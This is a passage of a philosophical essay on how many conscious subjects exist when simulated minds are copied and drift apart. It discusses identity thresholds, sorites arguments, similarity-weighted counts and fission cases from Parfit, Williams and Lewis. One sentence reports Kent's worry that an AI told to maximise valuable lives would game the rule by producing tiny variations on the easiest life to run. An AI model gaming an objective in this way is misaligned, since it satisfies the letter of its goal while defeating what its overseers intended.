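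*d*(A, B) = 6, *d*(B, C) = 6, *d*(A, C) = 12

Runs A and B are within 10 bits of each other, and so are B and C, so each pair produces the same subject. A and C must then produce the same subject too. But A and C differ on 12 bits, so according to the threshold they produce two subjects.

A 10-bit threshold is a problematic criterion because being the same subject is transitive, unlike being within 10 bits. (A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C.) Gottlob Frege said that two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel. A size threshold has the same form, since it assigns two runs the same subject exactly when the difference between them is small enough. Carrara and Gaio explain in *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria* that the relation in such a criterion must be transitive because identity is,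 and that many otherwise plausible criteria fail this test. For example, if we call two lengths the same whenever our measurements can't separate them, many differences too small to measure can add up to a measurable one.

The same contradiction arises for any limit *k* from 1 to 999, because we can choose B to differ from A in *k* bits, and C to differ from A in those bits and one more. The only limits that avoid it are 0, which is the physical threshold, and 1,000, under which no amount of drift produces a second subject.

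Carrara and Gaio discuss two repairs proposed by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. His approach "from above" replaces the faulty relation with the smallest transitive relation that includes it. Two runs would then share a subject if they are connected by a chain in which each run differs from the next by at most 10 bits, so A, B and C would produce one subject. But suppose someone switches off the machine running B. No chain would then connect A and C, so there would be two subjects instead of one, although nothing has changed in the two machines still running.

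Adding computers has the opposite effect. Two simulated people with nothing in common differ on about 500 bits, so 49 suitably chosen runs between them would complete a chain and make them one subject. In an infinite universe that contains every possible human brain state, these chains presumably already exist, and all human beings would be a single subject. That can't be right for subjects in the narrow sense, since one person's headache and another's view of the sea are not parts of one overall experience.

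Williamson's approach "from below" is to find the largest transitive relation that never joins runs more than 10 bits apart. Here two relations tie for largest, one grouping B with A and the other grouping B with C. Carrara and Gaio also describe Rafael De Clercq and Leon Horsten's method of choosing the repair that reclassifies the fewest pairs. This too produces a tie, because putting all three runs together reclassifies one pair (A and C), and so does putting B with only A or only C.

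Someone could instead deny that each run produces exactly one subject. B would then produce two, one shared with A and one shared with C. But B would produce its second experience only because C's machine was running somewhere, and would stop producing it when that machine shut down.

A limit in bits also depends on how engineers store the data. Suppose a second set of machines runs the same three simulations but stores every bit three times to guard against errors. The distance between A and B triples to 18, so the same two simulated people are one subject on the first set of machines and two on the second. Counting only "important" bits, or giving some bits more weight, might avoid this but would not make the relation transitive.

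The failure of the size threshold shows that the one-bit objection is harder to escape than it looks. If a single-bit difference never separated two subjects, every run would produce the same subject, even if one run simulated a violinist and another her landlord. This follows because single-bit steps lead from any state to any other, and being the same subject is transitive. So anyone who accepts Unification and holds that the states of any two runs determine a definite number of subjects must accept that flipping one bit can sometimes make two subjects out of one. The remaining question is which bits can do this.

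### Experiences that nobody can tell apart

For the experience threshold, a natural answer is that a bit matters if changing it changes the experience. This requires a test for when two experiences are the same. An obvious test is whether anyone could tell them apart, but indistinguishability doesn't seem to be transitive either.

Chuard and Corry's *Looks Non-transitive!* gives the example of someone choosing paint who finds that the first colour chip looks the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, but the first and third look different. It describes the view that this can happen as orthodox since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). If three runs each simulate a person looking at a different one of these chips, the test of whether two colours can be told apart leads to the same contradiction as the 10-bit limit.

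Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argues against the orthodox view. She says that comparing the chips two at a time proves little, because the second chip may look one way beside the first and another way beside the third. She compares this to finding that Michael was taller than Graham in 1990, Graham taller than Dan in 1985 and Dan taller than Michael in 1995, which does not show that "taller than" fails to be transitive. A counterexample to transitivity would need all three comparisons to hold at the same time for one observer.

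She also considers an observer, invented by Michael Dummett, whose eyesight is so poor that he can't distinguish clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. Hands at twelve and two should look to him to be in the same place, and so should hands at two and four, but hands at twelve and four should look to be in different places. Graff thinks no such observer is possible. If the hands are opaque and equal in size, two of them look to be in the same place only if one seems to cover the other completely. So if he sees the hand at two, it must seem to cover both of the others. But then he can't see them, so they can't look to be in different places.

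Graff developed the argument in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), and it remains contested. De Clercq and Horsten reply in *Perceptual Indiscriminability* (2004) that our powers of discrimination are finite, so unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one. Chuard and Corry add that some group of three patches might still behave like the paint chips, even if no long series of patches runs from red to orange with every neighbouring pair looking the same.

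The outcome of this dispute matters less for separate runs. Graff's claim is about things that one observer sees at one time, and each simulated person in the example sees only one chip. Whether their experiences can be told apart depends on what would happen if someone compared them, perhaps from memory. Such a comparison has limited precision, so indistinguishability could fail to be transitive even if Graff is right about how things look.

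A better defence of the experience threshold relies on whether experiences are exactly the same, rather than on whether anyone can tell them apart. If *e*(A) = *e*(B) and *e*(B) = *e*(C), then *e*(A) = *e*(C), because these are identities. A chain of similar runs therefore cannot make two different experiences count as one, and switching off B has no effect on whether A and C share an experience. This defence implies that some experiences differ although nobody can tell them apart. The first and third paint chips produce different experiences, so the experience of the second cannot be exactly the same as both. At least one of the pairs that seem to match must therefore consist of two different experiences.

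Williamson accepts that experiences can match without having the same character. In the chapter *Logics of Phenomenal Character* (1990), he derives a condition that sameness of character must satisfy and finds that more than one relation satisfies it. So in the case of the chips, we can be sure that the three simulated people are not all one subject, but knowing which chips match isn't enough to determine whether the person looking at the second chip is the same subject as either of the others.

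Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, argues more radically, from series of colour patches, that even sameness of phenomenal character is not transitive. A defender of exact sameness can reply that whatever relation Deutsch has found isn't identity. This reply assumes that every experience has one definite character, so that *e* always has a single value. If that assumption is false, the experience threshold has the same defect as the 10-bit limit.

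### A boundary that nobody can find

The sorites argument still applies even if two runs must have exactly the same experience to count as one subject. Suppose a run simulates a person looking at a red wall, and we change its state one bit at a time until the wall looks orange. If every state has a definite experience, there must be a first bit whose change makes the experience different. If the original run is still going, that change also creates a second subject. It is hard to believe that one bit could do this when changing the bit before it made no difference.

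Graff compares the sorites with a paradox about a woman who takes care of exactly those people who do not take care of themselves. If she takes care of herself, then she doesn't, and if she doesn't, then she does. That argument shows that no such woman could exist, and it also identifies the property that causes the trouble. The sorites refutes the principle that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, but it doesn't identify a grain that does. Graff thinks a solution must therefore explain why we can't find the false step and why the principle attracted us so much.

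Epistemicists think that one step is false but that we can't know which. They usually explain this ignorance by a margin for error. Our use of the word "heap" fixes the boundary, and slight changes in that use would move the boundary without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed the right grain would have made the same guess if the boundary had been one grain away, so the guess would be right only by luck and wouldn't be knowledge.

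This explanation doesn't carry over directly to subjects of experience, because the number of painful experiences in a building should not depend on how people use the word "subject". A sharp boundary would have to be a fact about consciousness, not language. But our ignorance of where the boundary lies is, if anything, easier to explain than it is with heaps. Each simulated person would report a single stream of experience on either side of the boundary, and an engineer would find two working computers in both cases. No measurement distinguishes one shared experience from two that are almost exactly alike.

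Graff's own solution is less suitable here. She holds that a vague word can express different properties in different contexts, and that if two things are relevantly similar in a context, the word applies there to both or to neither. The boundary is then never between the two cases we are considering, which explains why we cannot find it and why we find the tolerance principle attractive. This is plausible for "thin" or "heap", but it would be strange if the number of subjects in pain changed with the context in which someone talked about them.

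Epistemicism doesn't help a size threshold, because every limit from 1 to 999 leads to the three-run contradiction, whether or not anyone knows the limit. It does answer the complaint that nobody can say where the experience threshold lies. It is a weaker answer to Schneider and Olum's complaint that any cutoff would be arbitrary, since an unknown boundary can be just as arbitrary as a known one. A defender can say that the laws connecting computation with experience may contain such boundaries, as physical laws contain constants that nobody can derive. But then, for some pairs of simulations in agony, moving one simulated atom doubles the number of subjects in pain, even if neither simulated person could notice a difference.

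## A count that rises with the difference

On gradual accounts of drift, Unification is true of runs that match exactly, but a small difference between two runs has only a small effect. On one version, the runs share experiences where they match and have separate ones only where they differ. On the other, the number of subjects rises smoothly from one to two as the runs become less alike.

### Sharing the experiences that match

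Suppose two simulated people sit in matching rooms. When the lamps come on, each has ten experiences, including the colour of the lamp, the warmth of the room, a dull headache and a memory of breakfast. Only the colours differ. Philosophers call a particular occurrence of an experience a token, so two strangers whose headaches are exactly alike have one token each.

The shared-parts account applies Unification to each experience separately, and not only to a person's whole field of consciousness. The nine matching pairs then yield nine tokens, and the two colours yield two more. If A and B are the sets of experiences that the two runs produce, the total is

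|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B| = 10 + 10 − 9 = 11

If *m* of *n* experiences match, there are 2*n* − *m* tokens. When *n* is 10, the total is 10 if all the experiences match and 20 if none do, and each new difference adds one.

The eleven tokens form two overlapping subjects. One has the nine shared experiences together with red, and the other has them together with green. Red is unified with the headache, and the headache with green, but nobody has red and green together, so unity is not transitive here. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe the same pattern in brains that share tissue, and in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023) they allow that a network of robots might contain many partly overlapping minds.

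On this account, a tiny difference no longer doubles the amount of pain. The number of overlapping subjects still goes from one to two when the first experience differs, but there is only one headache before and after. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare this kind of jump to writing down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, then erasing the 1 and the 4. Two sets become one, {2, 3}. This isn't mysterious, because sets can be distinct while differing only slightly.

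They still doubt that every such field should be called a subject, since the slightest disunity would then create a second subject in a system that works almost exactly like a single subject. This worry is weaker for drift, because two separate computers already work as two systems. A harder question for the shared-parts account is whether a headache shared by two subjects is worse than a headache that only one subject has. If it is twice as bad, a one-bit difference matters as much as it would if the subjects shared nothing.

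### Whether two subjects can have the same experience

The idea that two subjects can share an experience conflicts with a principle that most philosophers have found plausible. Barry Dainton formulates it as the claim that an experience that belongs to one subject cannot belong to another at the same time. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, calls this the Exclusivity Principle and argues against accepting it without qualification. Perhaps a human being and her brain have the very same token experiences. Or perhaps a person shares with her left hemisphere the feelings in her right hand, but not those in her left hand.

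Anyone who accepts Unification has a further reason to question the Exclusivity Principle, because the principle turns Unification into a threshold account. When the lamps come on and the colours differ, there are two subjects. If they can't share any experiences, each must now have its own warmth, headache and memory of breakfast. A difference in one experience then turns ten token experiences into twenty.

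However, Roelofs thinks that experiences of different subjects can probably be unified only if the subjects overlap, either by sharing parts or by one being part of the other. Two computers in different cities have no hardware in common. Their subjects could overlap if a subject is just a bundle of experiences, but then the overlap would consist of shared experiences, which are what needs defending. So the case for sharing between separate runs has to rest on Unification, and people who reject Unification have little reason to accept that separate runs share experiences.

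### The objection from holism

Experiences also affect one another. A headache might feel sharper in red light than in green. Roelofs sets out an objection to sharing that starts from this fact:

1. When experiences are unified, each usually feels different from how it would feel in isolation.
2. A subject who had one of them without the others would have it in isolation.
3. A shared experience would therefore both depend on the others and be independent of them, which is impossible.

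The objection is part of a wider debate about phenomenal holism, to which both Dainton and Tim Bayne have contributed. They discuss whether a total conscious state is built up from its parts or the parts are only abstractions from the whole. If a strong form of holism is true, the colour of the lamp affects everything else in the field, so none of the other nine experiences exactly matches its counterpart. There would then be twenty tokens, and the shared-parts account would give the same results as the experience threshold.

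Roelofs replies that the argument equivocates, and that subjects can share experiences even if every experience depends on every other. The equivocation is probably in the phrase "in isolation", which can mean either that the subject does not have the other experiences or that those experiences do not exist. Someone can own half of a semi-detached house without owning the other half, even if their half would collapse without it.

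This reply works better for joined brains than for drifting runs. In joined brains, an experience that only one subject has can shape an experience that both have. But in drifting runs, the red lamp in one computer doesn't affect the headache in the other. If red light and green light make headaches feel different, there are two different headaches, and Unification gives no reason to treat them as one.

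A better reply for a defender of sharing is to ask how the colour affects the headache. If red light sharpens the headache by changing the states of the computer that produce it, this is more drift, and the defender can count it. Suppose three of the nine remaining experiences change in this way. Six still match, so there are 20 − 6 = 14 tokens. The objection is serious only if the headaches differ just because they belong to different wholes, even though the states that produce them are the same in both computers. It isn't obvious that this ever happens. Showing that experiences influence one another would not establish it, because ordinary causal influence would explain that too.

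Dividing the field into ten parts is also questionable. Schwitzgebel and Nelson remark that there seems to be no single right way to divide a field of consciousness into parts. They also note that John Searle and Michael Tye have argued that a unified field contains exactly one experience. If Searle and Tye are right, there are no smaller experiences to share. If a field does have parts but we divide it into a hundred instead of ten, one differing part gives 101 tokens, which is 1% more than for a single run, compared with 10% more before.

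Someone who accepts strong holism can still say that the second headache adds very little because it is extremely similar to the first. This argument relies on similarity instead of sharing, and needs a way to turn degrees of similarity into a number.

### An effective number of subjects

Ecologists have such a method for species. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, object that standard indices treat six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their own measure uses the proportion *p*ᵢ of the community that belongs to each species, and a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ between each pair, from 0 for total dissimilarity to 1 for identical species. The average similarity of two individuals chosen at random is

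∑ *p*ᵢ *Z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ

and one version of their measure is 1 divided by this average. The result is an effective number. A community with a diversity of 18.2 is slightly more diverse than one made up of 18 totally dissimilar species in equal numbers.

This measure concerns plants, animals and microbes, and it serves here only to illustrate how a smooth count could work. For two equally weighted runs with similarity *s*, a random choice picks the same run twice half the time and different runs half the time. The average similarity is (1 + *s*)/2, so the effective number is

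*N* = 2/(1 + *s*)

This gives 1 for identical runs, about 1.33 when *s* = 0.5, and 2 for runs with nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold define a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare species, but all of them give 2/(1 + *s*) in this case.

Two properties of the measure closely match what a gradual account needs. Merging two identical species leaves the diversity unchanged, which is the ecological equivalent of Unification. The measure is also continuous, so nearly identical species count as nearly one. Leinster and Cobbold illustrate this with a community of three species, with 10%, 30% and 60% of the population, in which taxonomists reclassify the largest as two species of equal size. If the two new species count as totally dissimilar, one of the measures jumps from 1.67 to 3.33. If their similarity is 0.9, it rises only to about 1.75.

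### What the smooth count gains

A smooth count avoids the contradiction that the three-run chain caused for the size threshold, because similarity doesn't have to be transitive. Let similarity be *s* = 1 − *d*/500 for distances up to 500 and zero beyond that, so that unrelated runs have a similarity of about zero. Runs A and B then count as 1.006 subjects, as do B and C, while A and C count as 1.012.

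All three together count as 1.011, slightly less than A and C on their own, so switching off B would raise the number of subjects. The effect is tiny, but it is in the wrong direction. B lies between the other two and so makes a typical pair more alike. It is sensible for a measure of a forest's diversity to reflect this, but strange for a count of minds to do so. A defender could instead use the highest count that any weighting of the runs produces. Adding a run could then never lower the count, because the new run could be given a weight of zero, and Leinster and Cobbold prove that a species with no members makes no difference. On this rule the count is 1.012 with or without B.

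The horse race also becomes less troubling. Suppose the program gives each of the 100 winning simulations a wall of a slightly different colour by flipping a different bit in each, so that any two of them differ on two bits and have a similarity of 0.996. The effective number for *n* runs with the same similarity between every pair is

*N* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

For the 100 winners this is about 1.004, while each of the nine losing groups still counts as 1. If a gambler weights the groups by these numbers, her chance of having won rises from 10% to 10.04%, instead of jumping to 92%. Adding more simulations barely raises her chance, because *N* can never exceed 1/*s*. If the changes reduce the similarity to 0.5, the winners count as 1.98 and her chance is about 18%. Her chance reaches 92% only when the winners have nothing in common.

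The shared-parts account does much worse here. There are now 100 overlapping subjects who have won, so a gambler who treats herself as equally likely to be any subject again has a 92% chance of having won. She could count tokens of experience instead. Each winner shares nine of ten experiences with the others, so the winners have 9 + 100 = 109 tokens against 90 for all the losers, and her chance is about 55%. Each extra winner adds a whole new experience of a wall, however similar the walls are, so enough copies would make her almost certain of having won.

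### Choosing a scale and a curve

A smooth count is only an illustration until something determines how similar two runs are. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes several ways to measure the similarity of species, including genetic similarity and the proportion of listed traits on which two species agree. For runs, one could use the proportion of matching bits, which, unlike a count compared against a fixed limit of ten bits, stays the same if engineers store every bit three times. But it would still change if they stored only some of the bits three times, and it doesn't reflect what the bits do. If most of a simulation's memory holds the layout of a room, two runs could match on 99% of their bits while one simulated person is in agony and the other is comfortable.

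Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge that there is no canonical way to assign similarities and regard this as an advantage. Strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical if we compare their whole genomes, but not if we compare only the part that determines how the immune system recognizes them. A biologist can choose whichever comparison suits the question. That works well for diversity, which they say is subjective, but anyone who thinks the number of subjects in pain is a fact about the world can't let that number depend on which comparison we choose.

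The shape of the curve is just as unsettled. This table gives the count at several distances under three rules. Two use the straight-line similarity *s* = 1 − *d*/500, and the other uses *s* = e^(−*d*/100), an instance of a conversion that Leinster and Cobbold recommend for its simplicity.

| Differing bits | 2 − *s*, straight line | 2/(1 + *s*), straight line | 2/(1 + *s*), exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
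| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 90 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 300 | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

If *s* is the proportion of experiences that match, the rule 2 − *s* is the shared-parts total divided by the number of experiences in one field. All three rules start at one and end at or near two, but at 90 bits their values range from 1.10 to 1.42. Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave a similar choice open for cases between zero subjects and one, where the number might grow linearly, logarithmically or in some other way. They add that it isn't obvious what could make a system amount to one particular fraction of a subject and not another.

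A small difference can have a large effect even when the formula is smooth. With *s* = e^(−10*d*), a difference of one bit already gives 1.9999 subjects, almost the same as under the physical threshold. A defender of the smooth count therefore needs an independent reason to prefer a gentle curve, beyond wanting to avoid the one-bit objection.

The arbitrariness is perhaps less damaging here than it was for a threshold. If we choose the wrong gentle curve, we miscount two nearly identical runs by a few hundredths of a subject, whereas a misplaced threshold makes us wrong by a whole subject. There may also be no exact figure, and so no fact about whether two runs at 90 bits amount to 1.1 subjects or 1.4. We would then not need to find the true curve, but we would have to give up the claim that the count is definite.

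### Counting subjects or weighing their value

A figure such as 1.05 can mean that two runs produce 1.05 subjects, or that they produce two subjects who together matter 1.05 times as much as one. The arithmetic is the same, and people who find a smooth count attractive may be thinking about value rather than the number of subjects.

Both ideas appear in the comments on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. One reader, making a claim about value, imagines a teleporter that makes 50 copies of a mind for safety and destroys 49 once the journey has succeeded. The reader does not think this kills anyone 49 times, and says that the other 49 matter only to the extent that they encode different information. Another reader, who is counting individuals but proposes no formula, discusses a case in which someone copies a mind and then tortures one of the two instances. This reader says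 that the distinction between one individual and two is not binary, and that a single individual "half-experiences" the torture at first, before the instances rapidly separate into two minds.

Kent treats this as a question of value. He distinguishes replication futility, the view that repeating a life adds nothing, from replication inferiority, the view that repeating it adds less than creating a different life would. He also explains that denying credit only to exact copies is too weak a rule, because an artificial intelligence told to maximize the number of valuable lives under that rule would probably create tiny variations on whichever life was easiest to run.

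To prevent this, he says, we would need a distance *d*(*L*, *L*′) between lives and a value function *V*(*L*₁, …, *L*_N) for *N* lives together, with limits that depend on how far apart the lives are. He leaves both undefined. If each of two lives would be worth *v* on its own, the ecological formula provides one candidate:

*V* = *v* × 2/(1 + *s*)

Nothing in this formula requires the number of subjects to be anything other than two.

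Ordinary cases favour reading it as a claim about value. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is very different from that of another in the same species and a similar environment. One can sensibly wonder whether a millionth ant adds as much value as the first. But if ants are conscious, a jar with two ants contains two subjects, however alike their lives are. Two people are likewise two subjects, and in their case Kent is wary even of the claim about value. He suggests that any sensible measure would make the distance between any two people alive today effectively infinite, and he warns that arguments for other measures could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize some group. He adds that the problem may remain, because if the range of possible lives is limited in a suitable mathematical sense, any large enough population must contain two lives that are as close as we like.

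A defender of the smooth count can reply that real brains differ in so many details that two ants, or two people, always count as almost exactly two subjects. That is possible, but it depends on choosing a curve to produce this result.

Pain provides another test of whether the smooth figure is a count of subjects. If it is, the discount for near-copies should be the same for happiness and for pain. But it is easier to believe that a near-copy of a happy life adds little value than that torturing a second, almost identical person is only 5% worse than torturing the first alone. If the discount seems right only for happiness, people probably care about variety in good lives, which is no reason to think that fewer subjects exist.

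The two readings also differ about the horse race. The gambler wants to know how likely she is to have won, and the value of the winners' lives doesn't affect that. A smooth figure can help her only if it measures how many observers there are, or how much of the observing each group does. Someone who accepts Duplication and merely discounts the value of near-copies doesn't need such a figure, because on that view the gambler's chance of having won never changes.

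## Which of the two is the original subject

Threshold and gradual accounts of drift give the number of subjects at each distance, but they don't settle what happens to the original subject. Suppose Unification is true, and two matching runs, A and B, drift apart until there are two subjects. On the ordinary understanding of identity, at least one of them must be new, because one thing can't be identical to two different things. But nothing seems to mark either one as new.

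### The symmetry objection

Distance can't identify the newcomer, because it is the same in both directions:

*d*(A, B) = *d*(B, A)

Suppose the second subject appears when the distance rises from 30 bits to 31. The distance gives no more reason to say that run A keeps the original subject and run B has the new one than to say the reverse. If a defender of this threshold treats the two runs alike, both subjects must be new, and the original must have ended when the distance reached 31. If the last bit to change was in B, that change would have ended the subject in A, although nothing had happened there. Similarly, under the experience threshold, if B's wall turns a very slightly different shade, the subject in A is replaced by another, who notices nothing.

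This doesn't prove that there are no thresholds. When a raindrop splits, the number of drops goes from one to two, and nobody expects either to be the original. But a person about to split would want to know whether they would survive.

Duplication avoids the question of which subject is the original in cases of drift, since both subjects exist before the lamps come on. But the same question arises earlier, when someone copies a run. There was one subject before the copying and there are two afterwards, and each seems to remember the same past.

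### Two ways to differ by ten bits

The distance between two runs doesn't measure how they came to differ. Let *s* be the state that A and B shared at the start, and compare two cases in which the runs end up the same distance apart.

| Case | Distance of A from *s* | Distance of B from *s* | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs change, in different places | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B changes | 0 | 10 | 10 |

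When both runs change by 5 bits, they have equal claims to having the original subject. When only B changes, A seems to have the original subject and B the new one. A threshold account could allow for this by using each run's distance from *s* to determine which subject is new.

However, staying the same is weak evidence of being the original. The state of a conscious run changes at every step, so A is "unchanged" only in the sense that it does what both runs would have done without some interference. For example, the lamp might stay unlit in A and turn red in B. If B had been the only run, nobody would think that those ten bits had ended the original subject, since people survive seeing a lamp turn red. B's subject therefore meets the usual conditions for being the original. A's subject can have a better claim only by comparison, and philosophers disagree about whether comparisons should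 matter.

The history of the hardware might also identify the original subject. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposes that a candidate for an experiencing subject must be a physically continuing process that inherits the consequences of its own earlier activity. In his tests on language models, live and copied states behaved identically when the random numbers matched, but he counts reconstructing a process elsewhere as a break in continuity. On this criterion, the old machine would keep the original subject, and the copy would have at most a new one. The tests can't support this conclusion, because the break is part of Khadangi's definition, and he says they provide no evidence of consciousness in the models. The criterion also doesn't identify the original if an engineer wipes the old machine and starts the program on two new ones.

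The two subjects could not settle the matter by introspection either. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, imagines a device that scans a man called Bob and makes a perfect physical copy. He calls the scanned man Bob0 and the copy Bob1, and supposes that both are conscious and equally convinced that Bob's past is theirs. Kent thinks the straightforward description is that one person existed before the copying and two exist afterwards. That gives the number of people but leaves open whether Bob0, Bob1 or neither is Bob.

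### Fission and the "only x and y" principle

Philosophers have written at length about this problem for human beings. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) discusses an operation that David Wiggins imagined, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit assumes that the man could survive a transplant of his whole brain. He adds that people have survived the destruction of half their brains, so the man could presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other.

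In a computer version, which needs no surgery, an engineer pauses the run that simulates a woman called Ines, copies its state onto two new machines, wipes the old machine and starts both copies. One successor, Red, sees a red lamp, and the other, Green, sees a green one. Most of the answers below connect Ines with a later subject by psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and lasting character traits.

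The puzzle comes from a principle that Bernard Williams relied on in the 1950s. Noonan (1989), in his book *Personal Identity*, calls it the "only x and y" principle: whether a later individual *y* is identical to an earlier individual *x* depends only on facts about *x* and *y* and the relations between them. Whether Ines survives as Red should therefore not depend on what happens to Green. This leads to a contradiction:

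1. If the engineer starts only Red's machine, Ines survives as Red.
2. If the engineer starts only Green's machine, Ines survives as Green.
3. By the "only x and y" principle, starting the other machine makes no difference to either result.
4. So if the engineer starts both machines, Ines is Red and Ines is Green.
5. Identity is transitive and symmetrical, so Red is Green.
6. But Red and Green are different subjects.

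### A fact beyond memory and matter

Richard Swinburne and Roderick Chisholm defend the Simple View, according to which continuity of body, brain or memory is only evidence of personal identity, not what identity consists in. In a passage that Noonan quotes, Swinburne says that when two later people are continuous with an earlier one, the evidence supports each candidate to some extent, but at most one of them is the earlier person. Perhaps Ines is Red, and the equally good evidence that she is Green is misleading. If so, it is false that she would survive as Green if only Green's machine started.

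Parfit asks what could make him one of the resulting people rather than the other, given that the two halves of his brain are exactly similar. A defender of the Simple View can reply that nothing else makes it so, because identity is a basic fact. But then Red and Green could match in every physical and psychological respect when they start, and still only one of them would be Ines. Nothing about how the machines work would determine which one. People who believe, as Swinburne does, that a person is a purely mental entity can accept this, but it is much harder to combine with the idea that running a program is enough to produce a subject.

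Swinburne regards continuity of memory as strong but fallible evidence of identity, but it is hard to see how we could know this. We normally learn that one thing is evidence of another by observing them together, and nobody can observe the further fact of identity apart from the memories and bodies that are supposed to indicate it. For all anyone could tell, a single run might acquire a new subject every night, with all of the old one's memories.

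Swinburne's main argument is that other theories must either draw an absurdly sharp line or allow borderline cases of survival. If survival required exactly half of the original brain, one molecule fewer would make the difference between life and death. If it required only approximately half, someone could be a borderline case of still existing, which he thinks makes no sense. This is a real difficulty for his opponents, but the Simple View also has a sharp line. If surgeons removed the brain one molecule at a time, the further fact would have to stop holding at some point. Swinburne's only advantage is that he can deny that a person's survival consists in keeping that molecule.

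### Division as the end of the original

Williams concluded instead that memory is never enough to make someone the same person, and that a person needs to keep the same body. In his example, as Noonan reports it, a twentieth-century man called Charles claims to be Guy Fawkes. His apparent memories fit everything historians know about Fawkes and plausibly explain things they don't. The same could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, and their claims are equal, so neither is. Williams then applied the "only x and y" principle. Robert has nothing to do with the relation between Charles and Fawkes, so Charles isn't Fawkes even if Robert remembers nothing.

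This means that Ines ends even if the engineer starts only one machine. Every transfer of a conscious program to new hardware would end its subject, however smoothly the experiences continued. Some people may accept that, but bodies can divide too. Williams replies that being a product of division is a real difference in a body's history, so neither half of a divided body continues the original in the ordinary way. Noonan answers with a case in which surgeons transplant one half of a brain and destroy the other. The recipient is connected to the original person in exactly the same way as each product of fission is. If he is the original, duplication again prevents the products of fission from being the original. If he isn't, it is hard to see why someone could survive a transplant of the whole brain.

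Parfit argues that fission may end the original person but need not be as bad as death. He asks how a "double success" could be a failure. The man would survive if only one half of his brain reached a new body, and his relation to that person is no worse when the other half also reaches one. A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare takes as a premise that "more you-ish stuff around" cannot turn survival into non-survival, and concludes that you do survive fission. Parfit concludes instead that we should separate what matters in survival from identity. He argues that regarding division as death would "confuse nought with two", and compares it to regarding a drug that doubles one's lifespan as death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time.

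This lets Parfit give up the "only x and y" principle for identity. He sketches a criterion on which two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and neither is also continuous with anyone else at the other's time. Starting Green's machine would then prevent Red from being Ines. Noonan explains why this looks intolerable. Someone whose brain is to be divided could survive by persuading an accomplice to destroy one half, but would otherwise cease to exist. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to pay the accomplice, who would secure identity but nothing worth having. He also holds that the principle is compelling only if identity matters greatly. If it is trivial whether Ines is strictly identical to Red, there is little harm in letting the answer depend on Green.

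Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, finds this hard to believe. We can be morally concerned about other people, but he asks how that concern could be like our concern for ourselves. If neither Red nor Green is Ines, her interest in their futures ought to resemble her interest in a sister's future. Parfit can reply that Ines's intentions lead directly to what Red and Green do, and that they remember her experiences from the inside, neither of which is true of a sister. The dispute is then about whether those links explain why we care about our own futures or only accompany something else that does.

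### One person in two places

Another way to treat the successors equally is to say that Ines is both of them. She can't be two different people, but perhaps Red and Green are one person with a divided mind.

Parfit shows that this is not absurd. He imagines that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a mathematics exam he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and works on one calculation with each hand. In each stream of consciousness he can see the other hand writing but is unaware of the thoughts behind it. When he reunites his mind, he remembers doing both calculations. It is natural to say that one person did all of this, even though the experiences in the two streams were not unified with each other.

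However, the two streams belonged to two conscious subjects in the narrow sense, so calling Red and Green one person would not settle which subject is new. Parfit also thinks the two could not be described as one person if the separation were permanent, since they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognize each other if they met. Kent similarly expects that even if Bob's two copies differ only in that one observes a 0 and the other a 1, the difference in their memories will influence their moods and later behaviour.

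Parfit mentions a variant in which the two successors are different people who together make up a third, the original. He asks whether a duel between them would involve two people or three, and whether a fatal shot would be both a murder and a suicide. He thinks it simpler to count two people and find a new way to describe their relation to the original.

### Two people who shared a past

David Lewis keeps the "only x and y" principle by denying that Ines was a single person. He regards a person as a series of momentary stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and Red and Green likewise share every stage of Ines's life up to the copying. After that, each has stages of her own. On this view, "Ines" was an ambiguous name for two people who both existed before the copying and both survive it.

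On Lewis's multiple occupancy view, a single machine with a single stream can belong to the histories of two people. At any time before the copying there is still only one conscious subject in the narrow sense, and the two people differ only because of what happens later. Duplication, which is easy to confuse with this view, concerns two machines.

Sider thinks it preposterous that there could be two people in a room where he appears to be alone. He asks why they don't weigh 300 pounds together if each weighs 150. Lewis can answer that they share their present stage and all of its weight. Lewis also says that we often count overlapping things as one. Someone who has to cross a place where two roads coincide has only one road to cross, and in the same sense there is one person in the room. Sider replies that this isn't really counting, and that Lewis would have to say there were two people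 if asked how many numerically distinct people were in the room.

For a question about conscious subjects at a time, I would expect Lewis's unusual way of counting to be the useful one.

 It gives one subject before the copying whatever happens afterwards, so it avoids the backward-in-time counting that caused trouble in the horse race.

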